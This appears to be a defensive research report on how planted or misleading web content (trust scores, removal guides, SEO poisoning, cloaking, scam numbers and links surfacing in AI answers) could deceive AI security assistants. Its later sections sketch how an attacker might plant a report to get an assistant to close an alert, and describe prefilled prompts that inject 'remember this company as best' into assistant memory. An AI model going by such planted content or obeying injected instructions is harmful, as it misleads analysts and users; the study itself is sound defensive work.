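The best-known file-information pages are VirusTotal's reports. Anyone can upload a file, and the page for its hash lists each security product's verdict and details such as the file's name and size. Smaller sites have a page for each common file name, usually with a description of the program and advice on whether to keep it. They often earn money from adverts or by selling cleaning software. Some of the details on all these pages come from the file itself, and whoever builds a program writes its product name and copyright notice, so malware can appear under a printer manufacturer's name.

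A hurried reader might take any of these four results to mean "safe":

| Result | What happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No detections | Security products scanned the file or domain and none flagged it | Whether the products can recognize a new threat yet |
| Not yet examined | Nothing | Everything |
| Categorized as business | A person or program judged what the website is about | Whether the business is honest, or exists at all |
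| Found benign | Someone analyzed the file or confirmed where it came from | Whether the analyst was competent and honest, and had the same file |

A clean scan of a new file is weak evidence that the file is safe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new files are malicious, and that scans in the first hour flag 10 of those 50 and 5 of the 950 benign files. Of the 985 files with a clean result, 40 are malicious, so a clean result lowers the chance that a file is malicious only from 5% to about 4%. A detection is much more informative, because 10 of the 15 flagged files are malicious (67%). If a file has a 50% chance of being malicious because it set off an alert, a clean result in the first hour lowers that chance only to about 45%.

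A clean result is more reliable when the scan is done later. If the products flag 45 of the 50 malicious files after a week, only five of the 950 files reported clean are malicious, or 0.5%. An assistant therefore needs the date of the scan as well as the result.

The example's low detection rate is plausible. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which Google Safe Browsing, a blocklist that web browsers use, flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites and took an average of 4.5 days to flag those.

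For *Understanding the Fake Removal Information Advertisement Sites* (2021), Koide, Chiba and colleagues downloaded 594 different files from websites that promote fake antivirus software. VirusTotal had detections for only 89 of them. By comparing file names and other details, the researchers matched another 189 files to known fake antivirus products. They don't say how many of those 189 files VirusTotal had scanned, so some may have had no detections only because VirusTotal had never received them. They also list 54 files as "benign" because no product had flagged them.

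VirusTotal's results can also change without any change to the file. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares reports from July and November 2019 and describes a malicious app whose number of detections stayed the same only because one product had started to flag it and another had stopped. VirusTotal had also dropped products that correctly flagged two of the apps. There is also no standard for how many detections make a file malicious. *Maat* (2020) points out that researchers with different thresholds can reach opposite verdicts from the same report.

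### Website checkers and their shared sources

ScamAdviser, one of the larger website checkers, gives each site a trust score from 0 to 100. According to Trend Micro's *12 Questions for* (2022), an interview with ScamAdviser's manager, the score draws on more than 40 data sources, such as the web server's IP address and whether the site lists contact details. A website's owner can add contact details in minutes but can't make a new domain look old. Maltego, which makes software for investigators, offers ScamAdviser's data by subscription and names police forces and tax agencies among the typical users.

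In *LOKI*, Paudel and Stringhini (2025) measured how often such scores miss scams. They used search engines to find 52,493 websites that their classifier labeled as scams, then looked up each site's score. About 38% scored at least 85, the threshold that earlier researchers had used to select benign websites.

Some of those high-scoring sites were probably legitimate, since the classifier makes mistakes. It examined 271,161 websites. If it caught 95% of the scams and wrongly flagged 3% of the legitimate sites, about 6,700 of the flagged sites would be legitimate. Even if all of those had high scores, about 29% of the real scams would too.

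Only 5,540 of the flagged websites had a rating on the review platform Trustpilot. The rating was "Poor" for 61% of them and "Excellent" for 12%. Trustpilot had marked 52 of the websites for breaking its rules, which Paudel and Stringhini take as a sign of fake reviews. Some of the "Excellent" ratings may also be fake, and others may belong to honest shops that the classifier flagged by mistake.

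An analyst who consults several checkers may be getting the same score several times. Get Safe Online's *About Check a Website* describes a UK tool that uses ScamAdviser's algorithm. Better Internet for Kids' *ScamCheck browser extension* describes a Dutch checker that ScamAdviser developed, which uses ScamAdviser's score as a key source alongside Trustpilot and others. ScamSandbox's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists user reports and trust scores from other platforms among its inputs. One misleading score can therefore spread to several pages that look independent.

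Some pages that look like articles about whether a site is a scam are a website checker's results written out as prose. Gridinsoft's *Scamadviser.com Website Review* (2026), from a company that sells anti-malware software, counts ScamAdviser's presence on Trustpilot as a positive signal and its low Trustpilot score as a risk. Gridinsoft's page on scamadvisor.com, a domain one letter away from ScamAdviser's own, cites a high score from ScamAdviser as an "independent security assessment". It also treats a Trustpilot rating displayed on that site as a good sign. The page warns that fraudulent sites may display invented ratings, but an assistant that read only the list of good signs would miss this warning.

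### When a category looks like a verdict

Companies use web filters that sort websites into categories such as gambling, news or business, and block some of them. A category describes a website's subject, not whether its content is honest. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) sorted archived websites from a criminal hosting center into categories used by OpenDNS, a filtering service, including "Business Services".

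Even people who look at the same website often disagree about its category. In *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names* (2021), three evaluators categorized 1,000 websites. All three agreed on 477 and chose three different categories for 100. A website showing masks and face shields, for instance, could count as either health or sales.

Many website categories are based on what the site's owner has written. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) describes a simple method that sorts news websites using the description in Google's results or on the website's own "about" page. This is reasonable for well-known newspapers, but the owner of a malicious domain also writes its "about" page. The domain name alone can mislead a language model. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives an example in which Llama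 3.3 rated witneygazette.com as medium credibility because the name suggested a local newspaper, although the site wasn't one.

An attacker could exploit this by putting an ordinary company website on a new domain and waiting for filtering services to categorize it as business. The domain might then keep that category for some time after the attack begins. None of the studies above measured how often this works against commercial filters. An assistant may also have few other services to check a category against. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) found only three free public services that supply categories. Cloudflare, VirusTotal and Google run them, and Google is retiring its service.

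### Removal guides

Someone who finds malware on a computer will often search for its name and the word "remove". Koide and colleagues studied websites that use such searches to sell fake antivirus software. They collected 806 threat names in October 2019, searched for removal guides, and trained a classifier to recognize fake guides. After checking the results by hand, they identified 2,913 such websites in 31 languages. The 1,451 sites with traffic data received a total of 73.5 million visits a month.

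A single site could have more than 15,000 guides and add dozens more a day. The operators copied titles and whole articles from legitimate guides and from each other. They also posed as helpful users to post links on Microsoft's, Apple's and Ubuntu's support forums. Download buttons on the sites led to 76 fake antivirus products. Two payment and referral domains handled 76% of the redirections that the researchers traced.

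On average, these sites took up 82.6% of the top ten search results for the names of threats. When the query was only a malicious domain name, the share was 88.5%. An assistant that searched for one of these domains in 2019 would have found little else. Search engines have changed since then. The domain names also came at least partly from a community site that publishes removal guides itself, so guide writers already knew them, and the figure is weaker evidence about domains that nobody has reported.

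Most of these guides would push an assistant toward the verdict "malicious", which was correct for the names in the study. The danger is that an assistant that trusted a guide's suggested remedy might recommend fake antivirus software as a legitimate tool. Ten guides that agree may also all come from one vendor's list of threats. Koide and colleagues searched only for known threats, so their results don't show how often the guides label harmless programs or domains as malicious.

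One of the domains that redirected visitors was reimageplus.com. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced that two Cypriot companies, Restoro and Reimage, would pay $26 million to settle charges of deceptive marketing. The FTC (2024) alleged that they had used false threats to sell computer repairs, particularly to older people. According to 404 Media's *FTC Goes Undercover Against Fake Antivirus Companies*, the scam included presenting VirusTotal results as infections on the customer's own computer. Accurate VirusTotal data can evidently support a false claim when a seller says it describes a computer it doesn't.

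### Enigma Software and Bleeping Computer

Honest advice can also come from people with a financial interest in it. In January 2016, Enigma Software, which makes the anti-malware program SpyHunter, sued Bleeping Computer, a website with a popular security forum. *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Bleeping Computer LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2016) sets out the allegations. Bleeping Computer earned commissions on a competing product, Malwarebytes, but not on SpyHunter. In 13 posts between 2013 and 2015, a senior moderator allegedly called SpyHunter ineffective or a "rogue" product and advised users to replace it with products that paid the site commissions.

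The judge dismissed one claim and let the others proceed. At that stage a court has to treat the allegations as true, so the judge did not find that the posts were false. Bleeping Computer countersued and, according to Digital Trends, accused Enigma of registering domains that contained the name "bleepingcomputer" and associating the name with malware while promoting SpyHunter. If that was true, a search for information about either company could have returned pages by its opponent.

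Bleeping Computer's lawyer, Herbert (2016), filed a printout of the Web of Trust scorecard for Enigma's website as evidence in the case. Web of Trust is a service that rates websites based partly on user reviews.

The companies settled in March 2017 on confidential terms, and Bleeping Computer removed the moderator's posts, according to Enigma's press release, *Enigma Software Group Resolves Bleeping Computer Litigation*, reposted by PEllis (2017). No court decided whether the posts were accurate. An assistant that searches for SpyHunter today won't find them on the forum, but their absence doesn't show that they were wrong. In June 2023, in Enigma's separate case against Malwarebytes, a US appeals court held that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a statement of fact for which a competitor can sue, according to Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023).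 Legal pressure may make warnings scarcer, because a company is less likely to face legal action from a program's maker for wrongly calling the program safe than for calling it malicious.

### How assistants use these pages

No published study seems to have tested how planting or altering a reputation page changes an assistant's verdict. The closest is *ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025), in which AI agents judged 2,400 websites in April 2024, half of them scams. The agents could search the web, Reddit and Twitter, look up domain data, and read the site. With GPT-4, the agent was right 97.2% of the time on four types of English-language websites. GPT-4 was right 83.3% of the time when it had only the address and the top page, so investigating further clearly helps against ordinary scams.

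The agent relied heavily on other people's opinions, such as reviews, complaints and trust scores, which appeared in 64% of its explanations. Bad reviews of honest websites caused some of its 18 false alarms. It also missed 33 scams, some of which had no reports on review sites, and it took this as a sign that they were legitimate. This is the same mistake as reading "not yet examined" as "found benign", and a newly registered domain would be likely to cause it.

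Nakano and colleagues argue that attackers would find it impractical to manipulate so many sources at once. That may be true of a website with a long history. But the owner of a new domain writes the website, sets up the DNS records (which direct traffic to it) and requests the security certificate. The owner could also add a few posts and reviews, though the registration date would be much harder to fake.

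Other agents don't consult outside sources. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product. The six models completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases, although they recognized 97% of the scam websites when asked directly. In a further 100 runs, two of the models could also use a search engine and website-verification services, but neither ever did, so they would have seen neither false ratings nor genuine warnings. A security assistant whose task is to judge a domain has more reason to use these tools.

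The agent in *ReDence* (2026) used earlier scam reports more carefully. While investigating publictradeinc.com, it noticed that two other trading websites listed the same company registration number, and it found scam reports about sites with that number. Before calling the site a scam, it also checked an official register and tried to confirm the advertised addresses and phone number, but could not. The shared number is better evidence than a trust score because the agent could check it directly. However, scammers can copy an honest company's number, so an assistant that skipped the register might blame that company.

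## Criminal campaigns that manipulate search results and adverts

The fake antivirus sellers that Koide and colleagues studied used search engine optimization (SEO) poisoning, which means manipulating search rankings so that harmful or false pages appear for chosen searches. Criminals also use SEO poisoning to steal passwords and run phone scams, and by 2025 security companies were reporting that some of the planted content had reached AI answers. These campaigns target ordinary computer users, not security assistants, but they show which parts of an attack criminals can already carry out, and some of their tricks could accidentally mislead an investigator.

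### How a malicious page gets to the top

The criminals first choose their search terms. Popular terms bring more visitors, but established websites usually hold the top places. Gootloader, a malware operation that began in 2018, instead used phrases with little competition, such as a contract clause specific to one jurisdiction, according to the FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026). These small data voids included "Zoning Government Definition" and the misspelled "Wyoming Bule Sky Laws". The misspelling may have been an accident, but very few honest pages would compete for it.

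Criminals then need a website for the page. They can build one, use a free hosting platform, or break into somebody else's site, which already has a history and links from other sites. Guerra and colleagues found that Gemini used their planted pages far more often on an established site than on a new one. Criminals have hijacked many sites. In June 2026, a police operation cleaned 14,971 websites that other criminal groups had altered, according to the FBI. All of them ran on WordPress, a popular program for managing websites.

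The criminals create links to the page to raise its rank, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. They can post the links in forums and blog comments, or hide them on other hijacked sites.

Criminals also show different visitors different pages, a technique called cloaking. A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, gets text full of search terms. A person who clicks on the search result gets the page meant to trick them, and a security scanner may get a harmless one. *Fake bank websites play dead to evade security scanners* (Markovic, 2026) describes fake banking sites that combine cloaking with manipulated search results to steal login details.

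### How adverts skip the ranking contest

A criminal can avoid most of this work by buying an advert. Advertisers bid on search terms, and the search company shows the winning adverts above or beside the ordinary results. A day-old site can therefore appear at the top even if no other site links to it. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) lists fraudulent adverts, SEO poisoning and hacked sites as ways for malicious pages to reach visible places in search results. But the criminal usually pays for every click, has to get past the search company's checks, and loses the position when the company closes the account.

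Criminals can also earn money from adverts. In *Huge hacking campaign uses spoofed Ghidra, dnSpy, and SpiderFoot security tools*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports on more than 100 fake websites that sent visitors through an advertising network that distributed malware. Some of the sites imitated tools that security researchers use to reverse-engineer programs or collect public information. An assistant that recommended one of these sites to an analyst would help the criminals reach a security team, even though the sites made no false claims about any alert.

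### Gootloader's fake forum threads

Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers, according to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Its operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware groups, which typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The ransomware attacks hit at least 44 victims in the United States and cost them about $28.8 million. In November 2026, the department announced that it and its partners had removed the malware from over 100 servers and seized domains the operators used.

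Gootloader's malicious code ran on hijacked WordPress sites, where outside researchers normally couldn't see it. In *Gootloader inside out*, Szappanos pieced the method together from fragments others had posted online. The operators added a block of search terms and links to each site. Human visitors couldn't see the block, but crawlers read it, and the site rose in the results for those terms, sometimes to first place.

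The links led to pages that didn't exist. When somebody clicked one in the search results, the hijacked site sent the visitor's IP address, browser details and search query to a central server, which Szappanos calls the "mothership". If the visitor qualified, the server sent back a fake forum thread. In it, one user asked exactly what the visitor had searched for, an account called "Admin" replied with a link to download a file whose name also matched the search, and the first user thanked the admin.

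Gootloader went quiet several times and came back in October 2025. Huntress' *Gootloader Returns* describes three infections from that period. One victim had searched Bing for "missouri cover utility easement roadway" and opened the first result. In one case, an intruder was exploring the company's network about 20 minutes after the malicious file ran and reached the domain controller within 17 hours. A domain controller is the server that manages a Windows network's accounts. In another case, which a separate team shared with Huntress, reaching the domain controller took less than an hour.

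The 2025 version also used a special font to disguise the names of the files it offered. In the page's code, the names were strings of meaningless characters, but the font made the browser display them as ordinary names, such as a guide for homeowners' association meetings. An assistant that read only the code would miss the displayed names, but one that also read screenshots, as Blue Helix does, would see them and could treat the mismatch with the code as a warning sign.

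Gootloader's cloaking could mislead an investigator without any planted report. After serving the fake thread once, a site blocked the visitor's IP address and the 255 addresses next to it for 24 hours. It also turned away visitors from countries that didn't interest the operators. Even the sites' owners often couldn't see the thread. An assistant that opened the site later that day from the victim's company would probably see a normal business website. A domain lookup would show an old domain with a real owner, and other web pages might well confirm that the business was genuine. These findings would be accurate but would support the wrong verdict. There would be better evidence on the victim's computer, where a supposed legal document was actually a program.

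Szappanos had to rely on material from strangers. He searched the web for a piece of code and found a page where another researcher had decoded it. He also found a copy on VirusTotal with helpful comments by an unknown analyst. A false copy in either place could have misled his research. He could check the code because a database from a hijacked site contained the same code that Sucuri, another security company, had published.

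### A support scam found in March 2026

The DFIR Report's *BengalSEO Part 1* (2026) describes a campaign that its investigators found in March 2026 and traced to an operation that had been active since at least 2015. They attribute it with high confidence to a group of people and IT companies in Rajasthan, India. The victims were people looking for tax software, antivirus programs or games, or for help activating a streaming service or a gift card.

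Many of the lure pages were on GitHub, Google Sites and similar platforms, and these pages appeared most often at the top of search results. The investigators identified 84 GitHub accounts that were active between January 2024 and March 2026. The group also spread links through forums and blog comments, and one lure page had 1,900 such links. The pages contained a script meant to add hundreds of hidden links, but browsers' security rules often blocked it.

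Clicking the button on a lure page started a series of redirects that included a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out automated visitors) and a browser check. Visitors who passed were offered the group's malware, disguised as the software they wanted, or a phone number to call. The rest saw a harmless version of the final page, whose button led to the genuine company's site. A security assistant that followed the links automatically might well fail these checks. It could then accurately report that the page had sent it to the real company's site, and an analyst might close the alert.

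Public posts on scam-tracking forums also helped to expose the group. The DFIR Report matched the campaign's indicators with these posts, which led the investigators to a company with a support call center.

### Scam phone numbers in AI answers

Phone scammers can deceive people with just a fake phone number, without malware or a fake login page. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, published in July 2025 by the threat intelligence company ZeroFox, describes a search for a travel company's contact details. One of the first results was a PDF with false details on a University of Michigan file-sharing site. ZeroFox found dozens of similar files there from the previous 24 hours, covering companies in several industries. It also found fake numbers on other universities' websites and on the site of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The scammers then copied the content to the book review site Goodreads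 and to Pastebin, where anyone can post text.

According to ZeroFox, assistants such as Gemini and Copilot accepted these numbers partly because they score sources by domain and score government and university sites higher. ZeroFox reports no test that separates this effect from the effect of the number of copies. If this explanation is right, it shows a weakness in rating a source by its web address, as the models in the test by Yao and colleagues did, because a university's address doesn't show who uploaded the file.

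CYJAX, another threat intelligence company, found over 154 pages posing as the support pages of 14 airlines. They were on a free hosting service and consisted of unstyled plain text, probably to make them easy for crawlers to read. Their unfinished look might make a person suspicious, but it wouldn't be visible to a model that receives only the text.

In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape reported that an assistant had given a scam call center's number when asked for the official Emirates reservations line. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates. Gizmodo names Perplexity as another affected service. The scammers had put the numbers on hacked government and university sites, on WordPress blogs, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews.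 Much of the text was written as simple questions and answers, like Gootloader's fake threads.

Aurascape believes this was the first real-world campaign of its kind, but ZeroFox had described a very similar one five months earlier. Harm had also been reported earlier. OECD's August 2025 incident database entry, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), records that people lost money after calling numbers in Google's summaries.

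Some assistants in Aurascape's tests gave the right number but still drew on pages that contained scam numbers. The company's examples show that assistants can also give out the scam numbers, but not how often either happens. The examples are still worrying because the scammers' pages had to compete with the airlines' real numbers, rather than filling a data void.

### Malicious links and downloads

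Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports how often AI assistants return malicious links. In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the answers (about 49) and made up 0.28% of all links (about 58). Perplexity returned the most. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

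Netcraft's 2025 research found that chatbots often gave addresses that the brand in the question didn't control, but these were mostly unused domains that the models had made up. The malicious links in 2026 instead led to live sites run by attackers. The two studies tested different kinds of assistant, so they don't establish a trend. But the newer result shows that criminals' pages get through the filters of major AI search services, even for questions about famous brands, for which the correct page is easy to find.

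Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional SEO attacks, but text written specifically for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Netcraft doesn't give the starting rate, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it was the remaining 0.22%, doubling it would bring it to only 0.44%. A high filtering rate for spam in general is also weak evidence that these engines would filter out a planted page that reads like an ordinary report.

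Chatbots may also have sent people to malware. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that imitated popular utilities, such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor, to reach people with powerful graphics cards, which the attackers wanted to use to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026. Victims found the fake download sites through manipulated search results. In April, Microsoft also saw reports that chatbots had included the sites in answers to people who asked where to download the software.

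The post's introduction states as fact that chatbots directed users to the sites, but Microsoft is more cautious in the details. It says that users "may have been directed" there by chatbots, and that chatbots appear in VirusTotal records as a possible source of the traffic. It also shows an AI answer with links to the malicious domains, which is good evidence that a chatbot recommended the sites at least once. It is less certain that anyone was infected that way.

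The campaign also shows how a true claim could mislead a security assistant. The malware secretly installed ScreenConnect, a remote-support program that many IT departments use. An assistant that searched for the program's name would find many pages that correctly describe it as legitimate, but it couldn't learn from them who controls a particular installation. To find that out, the assistant would have to check which server the program contacts and whether the company's IT department set it up.

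Some businesses try to influence assistants more directly, through links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to remember a certain company as the best choice. In another post, Microsoft (2026) reports many real attempts to do this. The prompt is an injected instruction rather than a false claim on a web page, but its effect could last into later conversations if the assistant has a memory.

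### A year of incident cases

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed cases from the company's incident response service from July 2025 to June 2026 to see how often attacks involved AI. Staff had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement, and 34 of these turned out to be real attacks involving AI. Sophos added four more that analysts had found separately, for a total of 38.

In 30 of the 38 cases, the attackers imitated AI software, and in 26 they used the name of Anthropic's Claude. Typically, a victim searched for an AI coding tool and reached a fake site, often through a malicious advert or a poisoned search result. The site might then give polished installation instructions that included a harmful command for the victim to copy and run. One fake browser extension had a 4.7-star rating from 67 reviews and a listed 10,000 users, so an assistant that looked up its reputation might have judged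 it trustworthy.

AI brands were common lures in the 30 cases, but Sophos doesn't give the total number of cases it handled that year, so these cases don't show how common such lures were among all attacks. The victims were looking for an AI brand, but in most of these cases nothing suggests that an AI system read or recommended the fake site.

In another 25 of the tagged cases, harmless AI developer tools had set off false alarms. A web page explaining that the tool often triggers security products could have helped an assistant reach the right verdict sooner.

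### What carries over to security assistants

Most criminals in these campaigns need a person to open a file, enter a password or call a number, and many people won't, so the criminals need a lot of visitors. The Gootloader figures work out to one known US ransomware victim for about every 570 infections. The true rate is probably higher, because the infections were worldwide and the count covers only US victims. A page aimed at a security assistant may have just one reader, but the assistant only has to read the page and believe it. If the assistant can close alerts on its own, no person has to make a mistake. The phone scams are in between, since the assistant has to believe the number is genuine and a person still has to call it.

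Targeting obscure search terms carries over best to misleading security assistants. It is easier with a new domain than it was for Gootloader's operators, who had to guess what lawyers would search for. The attacker may not need many links to rank first. Hosting on trusted sites carries over too. A PDF describing a domain as harmless could pass for academic research if it were on a university server, and the phone scams show that outsiders can get files onto such servers. The attacker could also spread the claim across several platforms to make it look established, as happened with the fake Solana interface.

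An attacker might use cloaking for a different purpose, to show the false report to the assistant but hide it from researchers, who could otherwise discover the domain before the attack. Hiding it completely would be hard, because the search engine has to crawl the text before an assistant can find it, and a researcher might then come across it in the search results.

Adverts are probably a poor way to mislead security assistants. An assistant often gets its results from a search service that may leave adverts out, and few attackers would want to create payment records by promoting a page about their own domain. An assistant that uses an ordinary search page in a browser, as Blue Helix does, might still see some adverts.

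A planted report can be plain text, with none of the features that scanners look for in these campaigns, such as malicious downloads and fake login forms. A hosting company has an obvious reason to remove a page that steals passwords, but may hesitate to remove a blog post whose conclusion someone disputes. The reward for the attacker is less direct than a stolen password but could be large. In the Huntress case, the intruder would have had time to reach the domain controller if the first alert had been wrongly closed for one day.

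None of the campaigns described here, and none of the cases Sophos describes, involved planting web content to mislead a security assistant. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because if a planted page led an assistant to close an alert, there might be no incident report. If the attack was discovered later, investigators would look first at how the intruder got in, and might never check what the assistant had read. To find such a case, a security team would have to review the searches behind its closed alerts, and by then the page might be gone.

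## Virus hoaxes, fake researchers and withdrawn threat reports

No public case shows a planted page misleading a security assistant, but people have believed false claims about malware, harmless files and hackers for decades. These claims differ in who made them and why:

- A hoax is an invented warning that spreads because the people who forward it believe it.
- In a deliberate deception, someone plants false evidence or poses as somebody else to gain something by it.
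- An honest error comes from a reporter or researcher who believed the claim.
- In an unresolved dispute, the publisher stands by a claim that others deny.

The difference affects how soon a correction appears. A newspaper or security company that made an honest error has a reputation to protect and usually corrects the error once criticism is strong enough, but an attacker has no reason to do so. Most of the false claims below also became famous, so people checked them far more than they would check a planted page about an obscure domain.

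### Two virus hoaxes

In April 2001, the antivirus company Symantec learned of a Portuguese email circulating in Brazil that warned of a virus in a file called sulfnbk.exe. An English version soon followed. It told people to search for the file, delete it and warn everyone in their address book. The file was in fact a Windows utility for restoring long file names. Symantec explained this in an advisory, which the mailing-list reply *SERIOUS (no, it isn't)* (2001) quoted that May.

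Recipients who looked for the file found it because it came with Windows, and this seemed to confirm the warning. In the terms used earlier, finding the file had a likelihood ratio of 1, since people would find it whether or not the warning was true. Kaspersky, another antivirus company, pointed out at the time that the message also said no antivirus program could detect the virus. A clean scan therefore fitted the warning too. The fake post by "Eve Snoop" did the reverse by explaining detections away as false alarms.

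Anyone who searched for the file name could quickly learn that the email was a hoax. One person who replied on the mailing list had typed it into Google and found Symantec's advisory. But many recipients trusted the friend who had sent the email and didn't search, and people were still forwarding it in December. One reader worried that the advisory could itself cause harm, because it reproduced the hoax's instructions at the end and someone might follow them (Spector, 2001, *SARC information on*). An assistant that retrieves a single passage from a long page could make the same mistake.

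A similar message in 2002 told people to delete jdbgmgr.exe, a Java debugging file that supposedly contained a virus set to go off in 14 days. *Hoax Circulating About Java File* (Bekker, 2002) reports that the antivirus company Sophos received thousands of inquiries in a week. Microsoft published repair instructions, but the damage was small. Microsoft's *FAQ from Security Newsgroups* told people not to remove the file, but added that those who already had would probably never need it.

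The corrections applied only to the genuine files. Symantec had warned that a real virus could infect sulfnbk.exe like any other program, and someone reportedly later wrote a virus called jdbgmgr.exe. If an attacker reuses such a name, an assistant searching the web can find many pages, written in good faith, that describe the file as harmless, so the assistant should compare hashes rather than names.

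### A research blog run by hackers

The closest known case to planted threat research came to light on January 25, 2021. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) described an operation that Google attributes to a North Korean government-backed entity. The hackers ran a blog about software vulnerabilities and at least ten Twitter accounts, which shared the blog's articles and each other's posts. After getting to know a researcher, they suggested working together and sent a programming project containing hidden malware. Some researchers' computers were infected shortly after they followed a link to the blog, even though Windows and Chrome were fully up to date.

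The blog's articles analyzed vulnerabilities that were already public, and Google doesn't describe the analyses as wrong. Some articles were guest posts by genuine researchers who didn't know who ran the site. The main lie was about the authors' identities, so checking the technical claims might have made the blog look more trustworthy.

One post did contain a false technical claim. On January 14, the hackers shared a video that supposedly showed a working attack on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Several viewers commented that it was fake. The hackers then reposted it from a second account, insisting that it was "not a fake video".

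On March 17, the hackers launched a website for a fake security company called SecuriElite, supposedly based in Turkey. According to Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers*, they also created profiles for its chief executive, its researchers and some recruiters, one of whom claimed to work for "Trend Macro". Google hadn't seen the site used to attack anyone, but added it to the Safe Browsing blocklist and exposed it within two weeks. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told security staff in April to guard against the campaign.

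Google was already watching this group, which probably explains the quick discovery. Another project lasted much longer. In September 2022, someone published a tool on GitHub that downloads debugging information for people who take programs apart. It could also fetch and run code from a domain that the hackers controlled. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) exposed the tool about 11 months later and attributed it to what was likely the same group. An assistant that looked up the tool in the meantime would have found public source code, several updates and an accurate but incomplete description. The tool's connection to an unexplained domain would have been better evidence of whether it was safe.

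The hackers wanted to break into researchers' computers, and Google reports no attempt to pass off a malicious domain as safe. The operation still matters for source scoring because Jia and colleagues didn't test an attacker who first builds a record of accurate research. This group had already done that slow work, and specialists had contributed to its site.

### False clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware

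On February 9, 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Olympic website went down, so people couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost their WiFi. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer and began trying to find out who had written it.

Researchers found evidence pointing to several groups in the attack on the Olympic Games' IT systems. Intezer, a company that compares malware code, told SecurityWeek that it had found fragments "uniquely linked" to three Chinese groups. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future found similarities with Lazarus, a North Korean group. In *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, the company declined to name a culprit and warned that a low enough standard of similarity could support a convincing story about North Korea, China or Russia.

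Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, examined each clue. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file whose name resembled those in malware from a bank robbery in Bangladesh, and like that malware, it wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Both details pointed to Lazarus, but the defence company BAE Systems had published them, so anyone could have copied them. Separately, 18.5% of the code matched a Chinese group's password-stealing tool, which was based on a free program called Mimikatz.

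A stronger clue was the file's Rich header, a little-known block of data that Microsoft's tools add to a program to record which tools built it. On February 13, Kaspersky noticed that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus sample. Its researchers thought this was too good to be true and didn't publish the link. Instead, they compared the header with the rest of the file and found that someone had copied it from the Lazarus malware. The header indicated an old version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, but the file referred to a component that didn't exist when that version came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010.

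Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper, uploaded to a scanning service a few hours after the attack, whose header looked genuine. The attackers had apparently built this version in a hurry and forgotten to fake the header. According to the references in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, Kaspersky published its findings on March 8, less than a month after the attack.

If ten companies had examined the wiper separately, each would have found the same Lazarus header. Their reports would have been honest, but they wouldn't have corroborated each other independently, because they all relied on evidence the attacker had written. A security assistant that found the ten reports would have no planted page to detect, so it would need a report based on other evidence, such as the affected hotel server that Kaspersky could access.

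In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* accuses two of them of developing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. The charges are unproven, but if they are right, the similarities with NotPetya that Talos had also listed pointed to the real developers. Talos suspected that one of these similarities, some unused code, was a trap. An assistant therefore can't identify the culprit by rejecting every clue that someone might have planted.

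Recorded Future's headline that the attack "remains unattributed" was accurate in February 2018. An assistant that found only that page today would give an outdated answer from an honest source.

### Burlington Electric and the power grid

On December 29, 2016, the US government published a report on a Russian hacking operation it called Grizzly Steppe and included a list of suspicious IP addresses. Burlington Electric, a city utility in Vermont, loaded the list into its scanning system. The next morning an employee checked a Yahoo email account, and the system flagged a connection to one of the addresses. The utility took the computer off its network and told the federal authorities, its manager explained in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words* (Hackett, 2017).

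At 7:55 that evening, The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The utility's manager said the newspaper hadn't confirmed the claim with the utility. The story was easy to believe because the US government had just punished Russia for interfering in the presidential election, and a cyberattack had caused a blackout in Ukraine a year earlier.

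The utility's first statement seemed to confirm part of the story. Burlington Electric Department (2016) announced that it had "detected the malware" in one laptop, though the laptop was not connected to the grid systems. Its scanner had flagged only a connection to an address, and the utility later referred only to suspicious internet traffic. An assistant that checked the story against the utility's website that night would have found support for the mistaken claim that malware had been detected.

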